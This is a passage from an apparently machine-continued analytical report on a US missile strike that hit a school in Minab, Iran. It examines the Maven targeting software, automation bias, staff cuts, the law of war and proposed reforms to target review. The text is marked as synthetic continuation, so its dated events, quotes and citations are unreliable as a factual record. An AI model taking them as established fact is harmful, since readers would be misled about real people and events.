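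Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, also blamed the institution. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

In September, officials involved in the unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that the software was also a cause. By their account, staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

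A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for supplying sound data or finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data.

These accounts mostly address different questions. Albergotti's sources explain how a school came to be on the list, and they are surely right that software did not give it the false label. (Software did create the error in a separate case Torpey mentions, in which a chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship.) Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody removed the school before the strike. The accounts conflict on how much Maven had to do with fixed targets. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they had worked on the inquiry, while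 Albergotti's were largely describing how US forces usually choose targets. But all the sources are anonymous, and officials may have their own reasons for sharing the blame with a contractor.

The claim that AI would not have made this mistake refers to software that compares old and new images of a site. Central Command could have used such software on the compound, but only if a reviewer had asked for it, and as far as anyone outside the inquiry knows, nobody ran it. The software Central Command did use relied on the false record and recommended the site as a target.

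Palantir's reply is partly fair, because the company couldn't know what stood at every location and its customer had the satellites. But the reply doesn't address the users' mistaken belief. Whoever trained them and designed their screens should have made clear what Maven did not check. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, so the task was technically possible. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty specialist, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

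If Bloomberg's sources are right, this was an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not measure. The false label came from the database, and reviewers took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Reviewers who think the software has checked the date of a photograph will probably not check it themselves, though they might if they knew that nobody had. Maven could therefore have weakened a human check that it did not replace, even while working as its designers intended.

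CNN's reporting puts more of the responsibility on commanders. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, and that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". As described, the warnings were about the list in general and did not mention the school, but an officer who had read one could no longer reasonably assume that a record was reliable because it had not been flagged.

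### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

In 2022, after a strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, the Pentagon set up a programme to look for civilians in places it might attack. ProPublica reports that the programme grew to about 200 people, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Under Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority, the programme shrank by around 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources said no one from any such team reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

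Former staff told ProPublica that they would have begun work months before the war, mapping where Iranians lived, worked and gathered, and checking the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at the centre, told AP that the cuts stopped its work updating no-strike lists.

It is less certain that the old staff would have saved the school. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. The school had been on public maps throughout the programme's best years, and nobody corrected its record then either. But the full team never had to prepare for this campaign, and a list of the buildings planners meant to hit would have given it much less to check.

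Critics of the programme had argued that the law of war and the targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Those protections alone did not prevent the strike at Minab. The cuts didn't cause the error, but they removed people who had a reason to check who was inside a target, when most of the remaining staff had been told to find sites to strike.

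### What each reviewer could have seen

The public accounts do not identify who handled the Minab file at each stage. But American doctrine sets out the stages, and together with the reported facts it suggests what each reviewer could have noticed.

The analysts who kept the database had the best chance of recognising the school, because they had years to do it without wartime pressure. The age of the imagery may not be much of an excuse. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, and the pitch and playground markings were already visible in 2018. If both dates are right, the picture on file probably showed a school, and nobody recognised it. The label "naval facility" may be part of the reason, since an analyst who had just read it could mistake a yard with painted lines for a parade ground.

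The planners who built the target folder could have seen the same picture. The label was correct for most of the compound, so a planner who checked whether the Guard had a base there would have found that it did. But someone had to set the exact coordinates for each missile. If that person chose the school building, as Amnesty's evidence suggests, they had to look at its roof and yard. This step would have drawn attention to the building more directly than any other in the planning.

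Target vetting, which is optional, should have come next. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If the command skipped it, the target never went through the one check meant to catch a false record. If vetting approved the school as a target, the problem is worse, because the agencies that do the vetting may depend on the same database.

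The lawyers and the validation board would have read a folder about a military site, and a lawyer can apply the law only to the facts in the folder. They could have checked the site against the no-strike list, but it is not publicly known whether the school was on it. It probably was not, because the official AP cited said that target developers did not know the building was a school.

The staff who estimated civilian harm would have carried the same mistake into their estimate. With the building listed as military, they would have counted the people living near the base but not the children inside the target. Their estimate may have been low enough to keep the decision from going to anyone more senior.

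When a commander approved the strike, the school was one of more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Nothing in a summary of the list would have distinguished it from a real naval building. The commander could have refused the target but had no reason to single it out. The commander could have found out how old the records were and which targets had been vetted, and asking would have been useful even with very little time.

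The usual second look at deliberate targets comes 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which here would have been between Thursday and Friday morning, the weekend in Iran. A drone would probably have shown an empty yard, although the pitch and the painted walls would still have been there. The crew that launched the missiles could not have seen the school, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates far beyond their sight.

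If these accounts are right, the final approval was nominal, mostly for reasons that arose before the approver saw the list. The information came from one record, and some users were wrong about what their software checked, so the review failed at least two of the five conditions set out earlier. Bloomberg's sources say the pace also left less time for further confirmation.

### Whether time, a linked record or a second source would have helped

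Suppose first that the reviewers had the same record for the Minab site but an hour to review it instead of a minute or two. They would have read that the site belonged to the Guard and that earlier reviewers had confirmed this. Those earlier reviews are the best evidence on the value of time alone, because staff did them over several years of peace and still kept the school on the list. An extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look outside the record or to examine the photograph without trusting the caption. Some people might have done so, and critics who blame speed are right that haste makes this less likely.

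If the databases had been linked, the analyst's 2019 remark would have appeared in the target folder, and a reviewer with the same few minutes could have understood the word "school". This would probably have been enough if the remark had been at the top of the file, but much less reliable if it had been on page 30 or had been a vague comment about new walls. Linking databases also brings in every other old remark. If 300 of 1,000 folders carried a warning, a tired reviewer might start to click past them, and CNN's sources say that commanders ignored broader warnings than this one. The link also would not have helped protect a school that no analyst had noticed.

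An independent check does not depend on that analyst. Someone who had not seen the label would have looked at a recent image and a public map and said what the building appeared to be. The building had a football pitch, murals, a separate entrance and an entry on Google Maps, so that person would very probably have said it was a school. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 buildings would take about 83 hours, or a long day's work for ten people, and US forces spent the 30 days before the war moving into position. Harder cases would take longer, and many military sites have no public listing to compare. But of the three changes, this one is the most likely to have saved the children, because it would have caught the error whether or not anyone had already recorded it.

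Even then, somebody would have had to act on the answer, because the findings of target vetting do not bind a commander. A correct record could have led planners to drop the school from the list, but a strike on the naval base, a few yards from a classroom, could still have killed pupils. Had planners known about the pupils, they could have attacked the base at night, used a smaller weapon on the nearest buildings or left those buildings alone.

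### What the unpublished inquiry could settle

Within a month of the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and described what happened. The Minab inquiry has taken far longer. According to members of Congress in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, which Central Command has held since. Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, and Hegseth said that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. United Nations investigators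 have meanwhile reached their own legal conclusions.

The full report could show whether vetting took place, how old the photographs were and what the analyst wrote in 2019. It could also settle much of the argument about AI if it describes what Maven displayed when it recommended the site. If the screen gave the date of the last check, most of the fault would lie with the people who ignored it, but their mistake would be much easier to understand if they saw only a rank and a suggested weapon.

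The published totals don't include how many other targets reviewers refused before the first strikes. If reviewers had removed 50 doubtful buildings but missed the school, Minab was a terrible failure of a check that otherwise worked. If they had removed none, there may have been no working check, and other false records may have led to strikes on buildings that happened to be empty.

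## What the law asks of the person who approves an attack

Whoever approved the strike on the Minab school approved it as a strike on a naval building, apparently without knowing that it was an attack on children. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), an analysis by a retired US Army lawyer for the online forum Just Security, separates three questions that commentators often treat as one: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. Officers can break the law of war without committing a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone.

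### The duties in Article 57

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, but not on civilians (unless they are taking part in the fighting) or civilian buildings. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a school is therefore no longer a lawful target. When in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

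Article 57 of the protocol covers precautions. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians and then sets out more specific duties, most of them for "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

- They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
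- They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality.
- They must cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". This duty also applies to the people carrying out the attack.

For the suspect warehouse, the first duty is to find out whether it holds missile parts, and the last is to turn back if the crew sees sacks of grain.

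The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It is still bound by customary law, the rules states follow because they consider them obligatory. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists verification, cancellation and proportionality among the duties that applied in the Iran war.

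Lawyers disagree more about how much these duties require. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* tells troops to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, contrasts this with the view of countries such as Australia, France and the Netherlands that an attacker must first have accurate intelligence about protected places and civilian routines. An officer can defend a strike under the American wording by citing the information available, but under the other reading a court would also ask why that information was so poor.

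In 2023 the Pentagon strengthened the manual's presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The presumption would have done little to protect the school at Minab, because the information in the record indicated that it was not a protected site.

### Whether the approver must understand the recommendation

Article 57 does not require the person who approves an attack to examine the evidence personally. Its main duties apply to the people who plan an attack and those who decide on it together, so a staff can divide the work of verification.

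The review of an earlier American mistake supports this reading. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the case in 2000 and said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. But it advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. This was advice to a prosecutor, not a judgment, but it suggests that commanders may rely on others if they have good grounds to.

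The same reasoning can cover software. An officer needs some grounds for trusting the result, such as knowing how often the system is wrong about this kind of target, how old its data are and whether anyone has checked them. The officer does not need to know how a neural network works, just as a general does not need to know how a satellite camera works. Orenstein writes that legal responsibility for verification "cannot be delegated to an algorithm". A program may therefore do much of the checking, but an officer cannot defend a bad approval merely by saying that the program passed the target.

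Proportionality leaves the approver less room to rely on other people or software. The approver can accept an estimate of civilian deaths from a specialist or a program, but Dorsey's objection to casualty cutoffs implies that the approver still has to judge whether the strike's expected military advantage justifies those deaths. An officer whose screen shows a target's name and rank, but neither the expected harm nor the expected advantage, has no basis for that judgement.

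Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that even a more informed approval can fall short. She objects to software that generates target profiles by selecting and combining the features it has found relevant, because the officer receives the profile without the circumstances that would give the data meaning. Her main example is a civilian who joins in the fighting and loses protection from attack only while doing so. Phone records may not show whether that person is taking part at the time of the attack. Villar has no such objection to software that only displays information and leaves the conclusion to the user.

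Her argument is strongest for lists of people, such as the one the Israeli officers said they approved in about 20 seconds a name. It is weaker for buildings, whose use usually changes more slowly. The line between displaying information and proposing a target is also less clear than she suggests, because an officer with access to the images behind a proposal and time to study them can still reach an independent view.

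No international court appears to have ruled on how much an approver must know about a machine's recommendation. The most defensible reading of the law is that an approver may lawfully rely on a system if they have good reasons to trust it for this kind of target and know of nothing that casts doubt on the result. Many advocates of meaningful human control want a stricter standard, but an officer who quickly approves an attack without ever having learned where the software fails would not meet even this one.

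### The reasonable commander

Courts do not judge commanders with hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had ordered it because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, and they never came. The judges thought his decision might have been wrong but was honest given what he knew.

However, acting honestly is not enough. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". An officer who does not read the available information therefore cannot plead ignorance of it.

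The spread of AI could raise or lower this legal standard, because the standard depends partly on what other officers do. If armed forces routinely compare old and new satellite images by computer, an officer who skips the comparison will look careless. But if 20-second checks become normal, a prosecutor will find it harder to show that a 20-second check was unreasonable.

### What is "feasible" when the attacker is in a hurry

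Several states that joined the protocol defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Orenstein likewise writes that what is feasible depends on the operational environment, the time available and the resources at hand. An officer facing a launcher that is about to fire can therefore lawfully do less checking than one planning a strike on a warehouse.

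Feasibility is difficult to judge when the attacker has chosen the pace. If lawyers consider only the moment of approval, a commander who schedules 1,000 strikes for one day can argue that a long review of each was not feasible, and any force could reduce its legal duties by hurrying.

Article 57 supports a stricter reading because it applies to people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them. Orenstein adds that the duty of constant care applies throughout planning. Kumar argues that any reasonable commander would have satellite images updated regularly, so that troops do not have to act blindly when they have no time to gather information. She also quotes commentators who say that a step beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a senior one, so the duty to obtain information in advance can "run up the chain of command". On this view, the general who set the schedule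 may have failed to do everything feasible even if an officer with 30 seconds did all that was feasible in that time.

The general can still cite military reasons for speed, such as surprise, but those reasons are much weaker for a fixed building that reviewers could have checked during the month before the war. Kumar notes that the *Law of War Manual* requires diligence but not every possible step. Even so, looking at a recent picture of a building before bombing it is a modest step.

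Orenstein concludes that the planning for Minab probably failed this test, because it relied on old data about a fixed site when unclassified satellite images showed that the site had changed. He treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building. For the attack, he notes that the general rule requires the target to actually be a military objective, while the American position requires only a reasonable belief, held in good faith, that it is one.

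A more cautious commentary, *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), points out that attention has focused on one strike in a war with more than 13,660 targets. A low error rate could help show that commanders had reason to trust their process. But nobody has published the number of other errors, and the duty to verify applies to each attack. The commentary also says the school was on an active missile base. Even if that were right, the base, not the school, would have been the lawful target, and planners would have had to weigh the children's lives against the value of hitting it.

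The duty to cancel an attack may also matter. Orenstein, relying on early press accounts, describes three missiles, although later reports say there were two. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents, and the second hit that room. If officers could have seen the result of the first strike, they should have reassessed before the next. If the missiles were already in the air or followed a fixed programme, investigators would have to ask why the plan left no chance to stop the attack.

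### When a mistake becomes a crime

Kumar explains that a failure to take feasible precautions breaks the law of war but is not automatically a war crime. To establish a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind. An officer who knows that a building is a school and orders a strike on it acts with intent. An officer who recognises a serious risk that the building is a school and approves the strike anyway is reckless. One who never thinks about the age of the file is at most negligent.

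Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed. To argue that it is enough, Kumar cites the Red Cross study of customary law and two judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In one of them, Galić, the judges held that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". Orenstein relies on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and generally requires intent and knowledge. He thinks a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. The United States has not joined the court, and its military lawyers generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately. When American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It denied that this was a war crime, saying the label is "typically reserved for intentional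 acts".

Orenstein wrote in March, when it appeared that nobody involved in the targeting knew about the school. Since then, reporters have described the analyst's 2019 remark and the warnings to senior officers about outdated intelligence. An officer who read such a warning and went ahead would be closer to recklessness than Orenstein assumed. But a general warning about a long list may not prove that the officer recognised a serious risk to any particular building.

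### What the UN mission found

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts reporting to the Human Rights Council, published its conclusion on Minab. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces the central paragraph. The mission relied on the available evidence, without an American reply to its requests for information or a full account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

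Even an attack with a guided missile can be indiscriminate in law, because the term includes any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither an errant missile nor damage from the strikes on the nearby compound could explain its destruction. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

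The UN mission's finding depends on recklessness. The mission considered the failure to update the targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective to be more than negligence. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission as writing that the United States directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

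Even lawyers critical of the war wanted a better argument. The Opinio Juris post calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, although it says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. The hardest part to prove is that someone was aware of the danger. Recklessness requires evidence of that awareness, most of which the Pentagon holds, while an outdated database shows only carelessness. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding.

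The White House's published response did not address the reasoning. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the council and did not "give credibility" to the findings. President Trump had said in June that nobody purposefully attacked the school. If true, that would answer an accusation of intent, but the mission had accused the United States of recklessness.

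### Commanders and the state

Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. Orenstein doubts that this applies to Minab, because he reads the Rome Statute as requiring a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute applies the "consciously disregarded" test to civilian superiors, but military commanders can be liable for what they should have known. Even under that stricter test, commanders may not be liable, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and there is none if everyone lower down made an honest mistake.

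Orenstein considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that they intended to hit a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, not to contractors or civilian officials, and the prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person.

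State responsibility avoids that problem. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that a violation by American forces is an "internationally wrongful act" of the United States, whether or not any individual is guilty. State responsibility also allows for knowledge spread across an organisation. A criminal court cannot combine what an analyst knew in 2019 with what a commander did in 2026 to establish one person's guilt, but both the knowledge and the act can be attributed to the state they worked for.

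According to Human Rights Watch, a state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate and prosecute where appropriate. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is an administrative investigation that establishes facts and makes recommendations. Kumar says it cannot meet these obligations by itself. The Pentagon has paid victims in earlier cases without admitting wrongdoing. Other countries have few ways to force the United States to do more, because it does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

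### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people may blame a human operator when a system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

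One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, abruptly leaving the pilots in control. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious errors. Elish pointed to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then required them to do it in an emergency.

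Military approvers are in a similar position if their names are on the approvals but they have only seconds to review each target. The dereliction charge shows how this could happen at Minab, because a prosecutor could more easily identify the officer who failed to update one file than prove a case against the people who cut the civilian-harm staff, delayed the new database or decided how many targets to strike on the first day.

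American practice only partly supports Elish's prediction. The navy blamed the crew of the USS John S. McCain for a collision that the ship's confusing touch screens helped cause. But Kumar finds that the Pentagon disciplined personnel in only a few cases after airstrikes that killed civilians. More often, nobody has been punished for a bad approval, which gives commanders no more reason to fix the system than punishing a scapegoat would.

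Defenders of formal responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, offers experimental support for this. Participants using an automated aid made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An armed force that judges its reviewers mainly by how many targets they process should not expect the same benefit.

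The participants also had something to check, unlike an officer with only a one-line summary. And an officer who expects blame for delays as well as mistakes may approve just as quickly. The reply to Elish is therefore convincing only when approvers have the means to find an error and the authority to act on it. Otherwise, a fair rule would assign responsibility according to the power each person had. An officer who asked for a newer image and did not get one would have a good defence, and investigators could turn to whoever refused the request.

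## Measures meant to make approval a real check

Blaming an approver is fair only if that person could have found the mistake, so many reformers want to change the review itself. An armed force could adopt most procedural changes without a new law. The evidence for these changes comes mainly from past failures and experiments, because armed forces publish very little about how well their reviewers perform.

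### Fewer targets and compulsory vetting

A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift protects the time for each review. If the limit is 24 in eight hours, each target gets 20 minutes on average, and a commander who wants 1,000 approvals in a day needs 42 reviewers. A commander with fewer reviewers would have to start earlier to get the same number of approvals.

Units could evade the limit by counting several aimpoints as one target. Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons had hit the Minab school and 12 other structures in one compound. If staff had filed the compound as a single target, a reviewer with 20 minutes would have had about a minute and a half for the school. The limit should therefore apply to aimpoints, with an exception for targets that are about to fire.

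Compulsory vetting would deal with false records that nobody suspects, which optional vetting tends to miss. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional to spare the intelligence agencies extra work, and delay can do harm. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target during the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria. He also recalled that restrictive rules led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result.

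Unlike Mullah Omar, however, the Minab compound could not move. Commanders could limit compulsory vetting to fixed targets and start it before a war, when a delay of weeks matters much less. The agencies would also have to consult sources other than the target database, or they might confirm its mistakes. A commander who overrides the agencies' doubts should have to write down why.

### Dates and sources on the screen

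Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated data without checking it against current images, according to Just Security. A screen showing the age and origin of each record would have made it harder to overlook that the data was outdated, and reading a date takes a second or two.

The screen should give the date of the newest image that someone examined, rather than the date of the last review. Staff had revalidated the Minab site several times, so a "last reviewed" line could have shown a recent year and reassured everyone. The screen should also show how many sources are independent of one another. The West Point cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested, which suggests that officers use information about reliability when they have it.

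Commanders may learn to ignore warnings about old intelligence. CNN's sources said that they bypassed such warnings before the Iran campaign. A stricter design would block any fixed target without a recent image until someone added one or a named officer overrode the block. This would take more time, mostly on the oldest files.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

A mistake can pass from one step to the next because everyone starts from the same label. To prevent this, a second reviewer who has not seen the label or the software's recommendation can look at a recent image and record what the building appears to be. This check would very probably have caught the mistake at Minab.

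The second reviewer must not change their answer after seeing the machine's. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people formed their own view first and still reversed it most of the time when a machine disagreed. A third person should therefore settle any disagreement.

A first look at 1,000 buildings takes about 83 hours at five minutes per building. Suppose ten of the buildings are wrong, and the second reviewer questions nine of those and 5 per cent of the other 990. About 59 buildings then go to the third person, who needs another 29 hours at half an hour per building. The whole check takes 112 hours, or one eight-hour day for 14 people.

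The method works less well when a picture reveals little about the target. A warehouse storing grain may look like one storing missile parts, and no photograph shows whether a man belongs to Hamas. To check such targets, the second reviewer would need the raw intelligence and far more than five minutes.

### Known false targets in the queue

A force can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in the files they review. Airport security services test X-ray screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. In a targeting cell, a small team would write false files modelled on real failures, such as a school still labelled as a naval building, and mix them with genuine ones. The share of false files that reviewers reject gives an estimate of their detection rate.

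Small tests can mislead because they give only a rough estimate of the share of false targets that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of mistake the team thought to include.

Adding false targets could help reviewers stay alert, because a larger share of their refusals would be right. In the earlier example with ten wrong targets among 1,000, only nine of the reviewer's 108 refusals were right. If the team adds 40 false targets, 45 of 144 refusals are right, and colleagues have less reason to see the reviewer as an obstacle.

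Adding forty false files increases the reviewers' workload by 4 per cent. The serious danger is that a reviewer approves a false target and the approved file reaches a firing unit. The software would have to remove every false file immediately after review, and commanders could reasonably insist on proof from exercises that it does so before they try the method in a war.

### Records of reviews and of what strikes hit

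Software can log how long a reviewer had a file open, which images they looked at and whether they refused approval, without taking any of the reviewer's time. The time a file was open is a poor measure of review on its own, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. A log of the images and reports they opened is harder to fake. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would require detailed records of how the military selected its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

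Units should also keep the files they reject so that developers can train software on them. The Israeli analysts in 2021 did not keep theirs. Someone outside the unit should read the logs, because a superior who wants more strikes could use them to identify the slowest reviewers and rush them.

Assessment after strikes shows which mistakes got through approval. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators of the Minab strike were to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried it out, and that the work was expected to take months. A full inquiry may need that long to establish fault, but reviewers on the next shift need to know sooner whether other targets on the list have the same flaw.

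Foreign Policy In Focus published a proposal for a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system's use in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation. The rule would give commanders a strong reason to prevent mistakes, but also a reason to deny them. It could also suspend a system without fixing what caused the harm. If planners had switched off Maven after Minab but kept using the same database, its other false records would have remained. Suspending strikes on fixed targets that had no recent image would have been less disruptive and would have addressed the cause.

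### What Central Command and Palantir changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

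Adding open-source information is probably the most valuable change, because public maps showed the school when the target database did not. The new refresh procedure addresses old records, but the public does not know how recent a record must be, whether a commander can skip the refresh or how many wrong targets the new flags catch. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

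Part of the technology existed before the war. In June 2025 Palantir engineers demonstrated a "Collateral Concern Check", which searches near a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. They told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it always uses the global no-strike list, and that the customer chooses the search distance, the other data sources and the number of checks. Such a check would very probably have found the Minab school if its sources had included a public map, but would probably have found nothing if it had used only the no-strike list. Nobody has reported whether Central Command ran one.

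More AI checking is therefore only a partial answer. It can cover thousands of targets quickly, but its value depends on someone making the necessary settings compulsory, and a checker that reads the same records as the targeting software will share that software's errors. Users could also repeat the mistake reported at Minab and assume that the software checks more than it does. If the screen listed which sources had and had not been consulted, users would be less reassured by the absence of a warning.

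By November 2026 Palantir's sales pitch focused on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Customers could test the claim by running the software on sites whose use they already know and counting how many schools and clinics it finds and how many barracks it wrongly flags.

Deptula welcomes such tools but doubts they would suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that a senior Chinese commander would be in a deep bunker, far from civilians, but he also expects strikes on infrastructure, which civilians use and often live near.

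### Whether five seconds is enough

Some reformers want Congress to guarantee reviewers a minimum time to decide. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a human decision window of at least five seconds before any "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the window if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

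ARI based its five-second window partly on research into how quickly people in automated cars understand the traffic around them. With less than about three seconds, they understand very little, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. ARI accepts that five seconds is near the bottom of the useful range and says the window is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

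ARI also argues that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. By that reasoning, five seconds does not give an operator control either. As an example, ARI cites the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, saying the crew had less than ten seconds. The British board of inquiry put the crew's time at about a minute, which was still too little.

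The people in the driving research also had an easier task than a target reviewer. They had to notice what was on the road in front of them, whereas a reviewer has to check whether a summary is true, which usually means opening another file. Five seconds might be enough to spot an ambulance in a live video and stop the attack, but not to discover that a naval building has become a school.

The rule would restrain almost nobody who approves targets from a list. One officer could spend five seconds on each of 1,000 targets and finish in 83 minutes. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would easily meet the requirement. The rule has more value for autonomous weapons, which ARI mainly has in mind, because a commander would need a reason to remove the human. Even there, it tests only whether a person had a moment to intervene, not how well they used it.

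ARI's second proposal would do more for the quality of review. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to provide a "model card" describing the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI cites Maven's early image recognition, which was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until the military added images from there. An officer who had read on a model card where the training images came from would know when to distrust the system's labels.

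### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) is a bipartisan bill from the Democrat Don Beyer, the Republican Tom Barrett and two colleagues. It would apply to any use of force "involving an autonomous weapons system or artificial intelligence-enabled system". The Secretary of Defense would have to set up procedures to:

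- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force;
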